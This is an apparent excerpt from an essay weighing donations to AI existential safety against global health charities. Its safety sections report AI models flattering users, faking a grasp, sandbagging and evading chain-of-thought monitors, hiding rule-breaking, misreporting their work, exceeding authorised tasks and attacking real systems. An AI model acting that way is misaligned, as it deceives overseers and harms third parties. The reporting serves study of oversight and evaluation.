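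Reinforcement learning from human feedback works because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. It fails when behaviour looks good to the person judging it but isn't. In one early experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Chatbots can learn to flatter their users for a similar reason, and a scheming system could also get good ratings.

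Donors can claim only part of the credit for the technique of training language models with human feedback. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Companies would surely have looked for such a valuable technique eventually, so safety researchers probably brought it forward by a few years.

### Interpretability

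Interpretability researchers once hoped to explain all of a neural network in terms people could understand, but in 2025 some of the leading ones gave up on that goal. Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler signals, after a method that needed less computing power did better at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, still saw real advances in interpretability but no longer expected it to be a complete solution.

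The field has had more success with narrower tasks. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an outsider without that access would, and failed. But one of the successful teams was not allowed to use sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, and found the objective by searching the training data, so interpretability was useful but not essential.

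A newer tool, which Anthropic published in May 2026, translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. When Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, it indicated that the model identified the exchange as a test in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Researchers need this information because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

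Interpretability tools were less helpful after a real failure. In 2026 Anthropic examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems while claiming to believe it was in a simulation. Interpretability evidence only "weakly suggested" that in some cases the claim did not match what was happening inside the model. The investigators learned more by changing the evidence shown to the model and rerunning it. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

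### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Evaluators test whether a model could do serious damage, for example by helping to make a weapon or by breaking into a network. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated network attack, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it weeks later.

These tests can change what companies do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies and monitoring everything it did. It also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development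 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency of this work partly to early evidence about Astra's abilities and partly to the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators can miss dangers they didn't think to test for. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audit "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

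The same investigation contains some of the best evidence that outside evaluators make a difference. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While its staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing to share transcripts with METR had made the company's own search more thorough before METR investigated anything.

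### AI systems that do alignment research

Some recent results come from AI systems that do alignment research themselves. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an early version in which Claude looked for ways to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test on ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

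For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The copies shared their results and tried again. A separate copy of Claude checked their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

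Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one each method closed. A model that rises from 40 to 85 out of 100, for example, has closed 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every score to do well. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

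The best methods reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also worked on a benchmark that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them did better than the untrained model in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These checks answer some of the doubts about benchmarks in the previous section, although a model might still recognise the conversations as tests.

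Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. An Anthropic chart shows Claude closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent, but it compares the winners of Claude's long searches with the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which implies the best person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

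Even that comparison favours Claude. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or improve it, so Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct contest. Claude's score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it tends to overstate how well the method works. If all 150 methods really closed 60 per cent of the gap, and random variation typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would appear to close about 68 per cent.

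Cost is a better reason to take the result seriously. A copy of Claude costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five copies working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher received for eight hours. Giving Claude a human idea to start from did not improve its results, which suggests that it may not need much guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

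It still depended on earlier human work. On flattery, 98 per cent of its methods were versions of one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. It also needed benchmarks to measure whether it was succeeding, and when it had only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, helped create two of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues use as examples. Donors can therefore claim some credit for the result, even though a company ran the experiment.

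Anthropic also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 used little more than 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But these scores cover only the ten chosen failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through long training on other tasks.

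The monitors found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Some copies of Opus 4.8 resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

If this research becomes cheap, a donor has less reason to pay people to do it and more reason to fund good benchmarks or work on problems whose answers nobody knows how to score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can already measure. Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is much harder to automate safely, because people may not notice when the AI doing the research makes a mistake.

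### The setbacks of 2026

Much of the monitoring at AI companies relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper in 2025 that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control more precisely what it wrote and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage.

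OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often. If those monitors rely on its written reasoning, part of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI doesn't think Astra normally tries to hide anything, and the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it.

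Several safety experts worried more about the example Astra set. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a network several times and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts told Fortune (2026) that they did not necessarily blame this technique for Astra's own opacity, but feared that competitors would take it further until nobody could read an AI's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

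Readable reasoning can mislead monitors too. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. Other safeguards that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the cause and train the same underlying model further, rewarding better behaviour.

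Critics can fairly ask what a decade of donations has achieved if the company with perhaps the most capable model cannot reliably make that model's successor report its own work truthfully. Pachocki himself wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree", as IT Brief UK reported. But donors can't tell from the fact that the problem is unsolved whether more money would help.

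There is some evidence that further training can reduce misalignment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the attack. The newer models might do better or worse in reality, since they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

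The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such gains may not be permanent. A new round of training can undo them, so the benefit of a grant to fix one model may be gone a year later. Funding a method or test that developers can reuse on the next model is likely to do more lasting good.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

The most popular alignment work has obvious commercial value. A company that can't release a model because the model lies to users has a good reason to fix it. OpenAI already pays a "significant compute cost" to monitor Astra's actions when outside customers let the model use tools. A donor who funds similar work may only be saving the company money.

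One forum author's dataset of 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and mid-2026 gives this argument some support. The author compared grants with the number of papers on each topic and found that the two rarely rose together, and one often followed the other by years. Papers on interpretability grew from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset contains only about $1 million of grants for that topic. Papers on learning from human feedback and related methods went from 25 to 1,777 with no grants listed under that heading. Evaluations received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments.

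The dataset is better evidence that research can grow without specific grants than that donors made no difference. The author collected events by hand and found many more from recent years than from early ones. General grants to an organisation don't appear under any topic, and neither does research that companies fund themselves. Donors may also have paid for early papers or trained the people who later did the work at a company.

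In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on superintelligence alignment, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. According to Kokotajlo, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024 (Nolan 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the industry, and OpenAI most of all, has invested so little in alignment that its profits are now suffering.

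If Mowshowitz is right, companies didn't pay for enough useful work even when it was in their interest. But they have now felt the consequences, which should make them spend more. OpenAI's chief scientist promised in his September essay that the company would keep looking for technical solutions and hold back further scaling if necessary. He also wants mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors or governments, so he evidently doesn't expect voluntary spending to be enough.

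The donor's calculation depends on how much company spending a donation replaces. Using Jones's low values, an extra $1 million for the field saves about 440 lives in expectation, compared with 200 at the health charity. If companies cut their own safety spending by 55 cents for each dollar donated, the two donations save about the same number of lives. Companies might cut more than that when donations fund work that makes chatbots politer, and very little when they fund outside investigations. Companies also have a weak incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable if that makes the models less capable than a competitor's.

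### Does alignment work speed up the race?

Some people who are very worried about AI object to funding alignment research on different grounds, arguing that it may bring dangerous AI closer. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and sales pay for the next model. The usual example is learning from human feedback.

GPT-6.1 Astra strengthens the objection that alignment research speeds up the AI race. OpenAI held the model back because of its alignment rather than its capabilities, so a better alignment method would have put a more powerful product on the market sooner. But a company under more pressure might have released the model with its faults, and in that case alignment research would have made the race safer. The research speeds up the race most when companies would otherwise wait.

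Other kinds of safety work are less likely to speed up AI development. A test that finds a dangerous capability can delay a release, and a monitor that blocks an agent's actions usually makes the product slower or more expensive. A donor worried about the AI race could fund this work and leave it to the companies to make their models polite and obedient.

The standard example of a safety grant that backfired is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, in 2017. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied the money, have no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India. The grant also gave Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later and is now one of the companies that people in AI safety fear most.

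The grant probably wasn't decisive, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times as much, and OpenAI had other rich backers from the start. But a small acceleration could still have done a lot of harm. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and each extra year of preparation would cut it by a hundredth of that. A year's delay would then save 800,000 lives in expectation, and a day's delay about 2,200. The health charity could have saved 6,000 lives with the $30 million, so bringing dangerous AI forward by three days would have outweighed that benefit.

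The same numbers could justify the grant if the board seat made OpenAI even slightly more careful. Nobody can tell which effect was larger, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the money. But the board seat did not keep OpenAI out of the commercial race, which should make donors sceptical when a leading AI company offers influence in return for money.

OpenAI has argued that AI progress helps safety because people learn to align and live with AI better when they have real systems to study and those systems improve gradually (*Planning for AGI and Beyond*, discussed in Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*). Chen and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since nobody could have used an AI from 2017 to search for alignment methods. But the argument justifies faster progress only if alignment improves faster than the danger grows, and OpenAI's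 statements in 2026 suggest that it hasn't.

The 2017 grant is also weak evidence about what further funding would do. Coefficient's largest recent grants went to organisations that study and test AI systems, not to companies competing to build the most powerful ones. These organisations could still speed up the race indirectly, for example by publishing methods that companies use in their products, but critics would have to make that case for each grant.

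### Can the field absorb more money?

Coefficient Giving says that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. A critic could read this as an admission that the field has more money than it can spend well.

Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones, so some useful work still lacks funding. Spending money to hire more grantmakers can also partly solve the shortage of them. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, wrote that his team had tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and that it thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same, which is encouraging, although the team was judging its own grants.

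Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, shows how quickly the field is trying to grow. Resolution is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whose estimate of humanity's chances appeared earlier. *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that within a couple of months Resolution had merged with another research group, Timaeus, and was approaching 30 staff, which puts the grant at more than $5 million per person. Resolution was already looking for someone to help raise roughly ten times the amount of the grant.

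Resolution plans to combine automated alignment research with mathematical theory, and argues that this requires a large organisation with a lot of computing power. If it spent the $160 million over four years with an average of 100 staff, it would have $400,000 per person each year for salaries, computing and everything else. That is much less startling, but it depends on finding another 70 good people. Automated research could also let the field use more money without finding as many people, since donors can buy computing time immediately.

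Coefficient has also increased its giving by approving grants faster. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting it up, has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, but mathematical ability doesn't guarantee useful safety research, and 12 days is not long to assess what the institute would achieve. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient thinks delay is worse than some mistakes because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Someone who expects it in 2060 should be much less willing to accept those mistakes.

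Other funders have seen the number of good applicants grow. Mowshowitz, as thezvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications when he first advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. There were plenty in 2024, and in 2025 there were more high-quality ones than the fund could support. He admits that he didn't have time to investigate all of them seriously, so his impression is better evidence that organisations wanted money than that they would use it well.

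Growth can still make each new dollar less useful. Suppose the field has 2,000 researchers who cost $500,000 each, or $1 billion in all. Donors add $200 million, but good people are so scarce that most of it goes to higher pay and only 100 more join. Each new researcher then costs $2 million, four times the average. If Jones's low values assumed that the number of researchers would grow in proportion to funding, an extra $1 million would save about 110 lives instead of 440, fewer than the health charity would save.

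Some people in the AI safety movement already accept that research can't absorb the billions that may come from AI fortunes. One proposal is to spend most of the money on films, advertising and political campaigns, which can take in huge sums at once. That would avoid the shortage of researchers, but the results of alignment research would then be a poor guide to what the money achieves.

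## Whether the money would do more good in global health

If AI existential safety can't use billions of dollars well, donors need somewhere better to send the money. The usual suggestion is a health charity that saves a life for about $5,000.

### What $5,000 buys

The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends four programmes. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives the average cost of saving a life through the grants GiveWell directed to them from 2022 to 2024.

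| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Cash for parents who get their babies vaccinated | $146 per baby | $4,500 |

Malaria medicine costs $7 per child but $4,000 per life saved, because most children who take it would have survived anyway. About 570 children take it for each one it saves. Nobody can tell which child that was, so GiveWell relies on trials that compare children who received the medicine with similar children who didn't. *Want to help save the most lives possible*, a guide for donors, reports that GiveWell combined the results of such trials and found that young children who took the medicine had 79 per cent less malaria.

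GiveWell then has to estimate how many deaths those cases would have caused. Some trials avoid this step by counting deaths directly. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which mass distribution of the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14 per cent.

A treatment that works in trials helps only if it reaches children, so charities also check what happens afterwards. In Uganda, for example, surveyors visit homes to check whether families still have their nets, whether they use them and what condition the nets are in. If half the nets went unused, saving a life would cost about $11,000 instead of $5,500, and the surveyors would find the problem.

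Of the four programmes, vitamin A has the lowest cost per life, but GiveWell rates the evidence for it slightly below the rest because results vary between studies. All the figures are forecasts that involve some judgment, for instance about what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) says the organisation directed $427 million in 2025 and expects to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The cost per life is probably a little lower, since some of the money went to programmes with other aims, such as raising incomes.

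### The gap left by the aid cuts

In early 2025 the Trump administration cut the US Agency for International Development, and health programmes faced stop-work orders, frozen payments and layoffs. GiveWell responded with 25 grants worth $53 million, two-thirds of it to prevent and treat malaria. By July 2026 it had spent about another $50 million that year on gaps left by the cuts, including in HIV treatment and family planning.

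The remaining need is far larger. More than four million children under five die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and seven-eighths of those deaths would not happen if children there died at the same rate as in rich countries. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, sought at least $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion. Its chief executive has said that every $1.5 billion it lacks puts 1.1 million lives at risk. That would be about $1,400 per life, although the estimate comes from an organisation that was asking for money.

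Aid cuts strengthen the case for giving to global health. When a government stops paying for a good programme, a donor can keep it going without finding or designing a new one. GiveWell thought at the end of 2025 that needs were greater than a year earlier and would keep growing. But if the government would soon have restored the funding anyway, the donor has only saved the government money.

### The break-even sum

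At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so $1 billion spent on AI existential safety saves as many lives in expectation if it cuts the risk of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.0024 percentage points. That reduction is a smaller fraction of the total risk if the risk is large.

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
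|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | 0.64% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

To favour AI safety over global health, someone who puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent needs to believe only that $1 billion, a little over half of what philanthropists are giving the field this year, would remove about one part in 4,000 of that risk. If they put the risk at 0.01 per cent, they need to believe the same money would remove a quarter of it, which would be a remarkable achievement for any research programme.

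Reasonable changes to the other numbers matter much less, and none moves the break-even point by more than about a factor of two. If saving a life costs $3,500, the break-even cut rises to 0.0035 percentage points, and if it costs $10,000, the cut falls to 0.0012. If we count years of life instead of lives, and assume that a saved child gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the break-even cut is 0.0037 points. If the catastrophe kills 5 billion people instead of everyone, it is 0.004.

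The dispute therefore depends mostly on how much safety a dollar buys. Two economic arguments for spending more on safety have to assume an answer, and their assumptions differ greatly.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which it faces after ten years. In his baseline case the risk is 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 per cent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 per cent, so each dollar achieves less than the one before.

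Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk of zero to 2 per cent and a removable share of anything from none to all of it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent (more than $310 billion a year for the United States) in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly when the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

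These results look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. The optimal spending in the model's baseline case is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per American. That spending lowers each American's risk of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to count the cost of one year's spending instead of ten. If we count all ten, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero unless the risk is above roughly 2.4 per cent.

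His simpler formula, with η at 0.01 and the risk at 1 per cent, holds up better under this correction. It gives 1.8 per cent of GDP, which is about 0.18 per cent a year spread over ten years. That is still $56 billion a year for the United States alone, about 30 times what philanthropists now give the field worldwide.

The correction matters more for private donors. The $4 billion threshold assumes that one year of extra spending buys the whole reduction in risk. Below that threshold, the next dollar does more good in the field than at the health charity. But Jones defines η for spending that continues through the whole period. If a donor has to keep paying for ten years to get the same reduction, each dollar achieves a tenth as much and the threshold drops to $400 million a year, which is less than the field already spends.

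### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Shulman and Thornley make a simpler case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk at about 1.85 per cent over the next decade, which gives each American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe. They list precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and that they expect to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

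That cut would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

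Shulman and Thornley's argument is strong for governments that spend millions of dollars to save one citizen, but it doesn't carry over to donors. Worldwide, the precautions they propose would save 5 million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each. They think it is more realistic that the precautions would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. Both figures are well below what American road safety measures cost per life saved, but several times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life.

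The next table compares what these writers, and Greaves and MacAskill, assume $1 billion would achieve. It counts only people alive now. The rows for Jones's η use a 1 per cent risk and the field's present spending of $1.8 billion a year.

| Assumption | Cut in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's η of 0.01, if one year's spending is enough | 0.0056 | 460,000 |
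| **Break-even with the health charity** | **0.0024** | **200,000** |
| Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate | 0.00125 | 63,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.001 | 82,000 |
| Jones's η of 0.01, if spending has to last ten years | 0.00056 | 46,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's minimum | 0.00025 | 13,000 |
| Jones's fuller model, for the first dollars spent | 0.00001 | 900 |

The top and bottom rows come from the same paper and differ by a factor of about 500. Only the top one beats the health charity. A donor who cares only about people alive today therefore can't rely on these papers for the case for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill's argument, for instance, favors it over health only if future generations count. The figures don't prove that health is the better choice, though, because several are deliberately cautious, and Jones designed his fuller model for spending on the scale of a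 national economy. The first billion, spent on the best ideas, could achieve much more than his curve implies.

### Is it fair to compare guesses with trials?

Critics reply that the effect per dollar is invented. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, by asking us to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours. They claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, which they call "a low bar". But this only restates the estimate in another form, so it gives doubters no new reason to accept it.

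Their argument about pandemics is stronger. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic precautions would cost. This calculation doesn't require a guess about how likely an unprecedented event is. But AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of precautions they itemise, and the record of past pandemics is no evidence of what that $10 billion would do.

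Some critics go further and say that donors shouldn't rank guesses against measured results at all. There is a good statistical reason for caution. Suppose that one of 100 speculative projects would save a million lives per $1 billion and the other 99 would save none. An expert always recognises the good project but also mistakes a tenth of the bad ones for good. A donor who backs one of the expert's roughly 11 recommendations at random will save about 92,000 lives per $1 billion on average. That is less than half of what the health charity would save, even though the expert honestly estimated a million for each recommended project.

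That is a reason to discount speculative estimates, not to ignore them. If the expert mistook only 2 per cent of the bad projects for good, the average would be about 340,000 lives and the speculative projects would be the better choice. A donor who refuses to compare the two kinds of estimate still has to choose where to give, and that choice implies a comparison.

Another suggestion is that small donors should support health charities and leave riskier giving to billionaires. One reason is that a large funder can hire staff to tell good projects from bad ones, and in the example above, which option is better depends on that skill. Having less to give is not a sufficient reason by itself, since $5,000 buys the same number of nets whoever gives it.

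Safety spending might also make a catastrophe more likely, as critics say of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, but in Jones's model it can only lower the risk. Suppose $1 billion has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.002 points, which is below the break-even point. If the chance of backfiring were 30 per cent, the expected cut would be 0.004 points, and safety spending would do more good than global health spending. With these numbers, a 38 per cent chance of harm is enough to favour global health, so critics don't have to show that safety spending usually does harm.

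Bed nets can do harm, as safety spending can, but a trial would probably show the harm from bed nets, while nobody can run a trial to test whether safety spending prevents extinction. Global health seems to me the better choice for a donor who cares only about people alive now and has no firm view about what safety spending achieves. Someone who knows of a safety project with good evidence behind it could reasonably disagree.

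### Has effective altruism moved from poverty to AI?

Thorstad and others complain that effective altruists have moved money from the world's poor to AI. The largest funder's figures support part of this.

| Year | Coefficient's AI safety commitments | Coefficient's money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $100m |
| 2025 | $351m | $100m |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected | $1bn |

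The second column leaves out Coefficient's other health grants, so it understates the funder's health giving. Even so, a critic writing in late 2025 had a good case, because Coefficient's AI funding had grown while its funding for GiveWell's recommendations had stayed flat. Coefficient set aside $175 million for those recommendations in 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10 per cent of that year's giving.

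The case is much weaker now. In July 2026 Coefficient raised the $175 million to $1 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $3.5 billion, of which $2 billion is for malaria. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the rest of its health portfolio is growing too. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, global health had also received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's total giving by late 2025.

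Critics can still point out that while Coefficient's AI giving was doubling, it was turning down health grants that it would have accepted a few years earlier. Until July 2026, it expected health grants to save a year of healthy life for about every $50 spent. It then relaxed this standard to $100, the same as in 2022 and 2023.

The shift towards AI also came from changed beliefs about AI, and didn't require anyone to care less about the poor. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient, spent most of his career there on health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes in Coefficient's annual letter that he changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he expected.

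Smaller donors seem to have moved much less. More than 35,000 people gave through GiveWell in its 2025 reporting year, and individuals provided $516 million of the $616 million it raised. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) lists few organisations that raise money from the public for work on AI risk. However, these figures don't cover careers, so they miss any talented graduate who chooses AI safety over malaria research.

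### Would donors move the money?

The break-even calculation assumes that a dollar taken from AI safety would go to a health charity. That is true for someone deciding where to send their own donation, but much less true of the field's funding as a whole. If Britain closed its AI Security Institute, the Treasury would be unlikely to spend the savings on bed nets. Investors in safety start-ups want a return, so they would be unlikely to give the money to charity instead.

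Coefficient is somewhere in between. It says in its letter that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". It tries to make the last dollar in each area do about as much good as the last dollar in any other, but it does this only "sometimes" across causes, and staff time limits its AI giving more than money does. Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away nearly all their fortune, so a dollar they spend on AI this year probably leaves a dollar less for some other cause later, though not necessarily health.

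If only 30 cents of each dollar cut from AI safety reached GiveWell's charities and the rest achieved nothing comparable, cutting $1 billion would save 60,000 lives instead of 200,000. The break-even point would then fall to about 0.0007 percentage points. Critics have to say where the money would go if they want society to spend less on AI safety, but not if they are advising one donor.

AI investments can also fund global health. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would receive future equity from those investments. If they do well, money from the growth of AI will pay for malaria nets.

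### Falling returns in health

If their funding kept growing, health charities would eventually be unable to save lives for $5,000 each. They fund the cheapest opportunities first, so later money has to pay for reaching more remote villages or for less effective treatments. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a programme that saved 200,000 lives a year from malaria alone would have to prevent a third of those deaths.

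GiveWell compares its grants with giving cash to very poor people. In 2025 it generally looked for grants that would do at least eight times as much good per dollar as cash, and its grants averaged about 16 times, so the average is a poor estimate of how much good an additional dollar would do. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum to six times, and expected this to allow about $90 million of extra grants that year.

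If saving a life cost $5,000 at the old minimum, it costs about $6,700 at the new one, so $1 million saves 150 lives instead of 200. That raises the annual threshold for AI safety from $4 billion to about $5.3 billion, or from $400 million to about $530 million if safety spending has to last ten years. Coefficient thinks GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than those of Coefficient's other health grants, partly because delivering nets and vaccines is easier to expand than research or advocacy.

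Returns on AI safety probably fall faster than returns on global health, since the safety field depends on a small number of skilled people. A large new donor might therefore do the most good by giving to both. For example, if the first $500 million for safety would save 300 lives per $1 million and the next $500 million only 100, while health spending would save 150 per $1 million at any scale, splitting $1 billion equally would save 225,000 lives. Giving it all to safety would save 200,000, and giving it all to health would save 150,000.

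Expecting powerful AI soon can even be a reason to spend more on health now. If AI arrives safely and makes the world much richer, that wealth will come too late for a child who dies of malaria in 2027. Coefficient argues that poor countries would also need less health aid in that richer world, so money saved for the 2040s would do less good than money spent today.

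## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Donors and governments could also spend the money that goes to AI existential safety on reducing the harm that AI already does. AI ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction takes attention, money and political effort away from these present harms.

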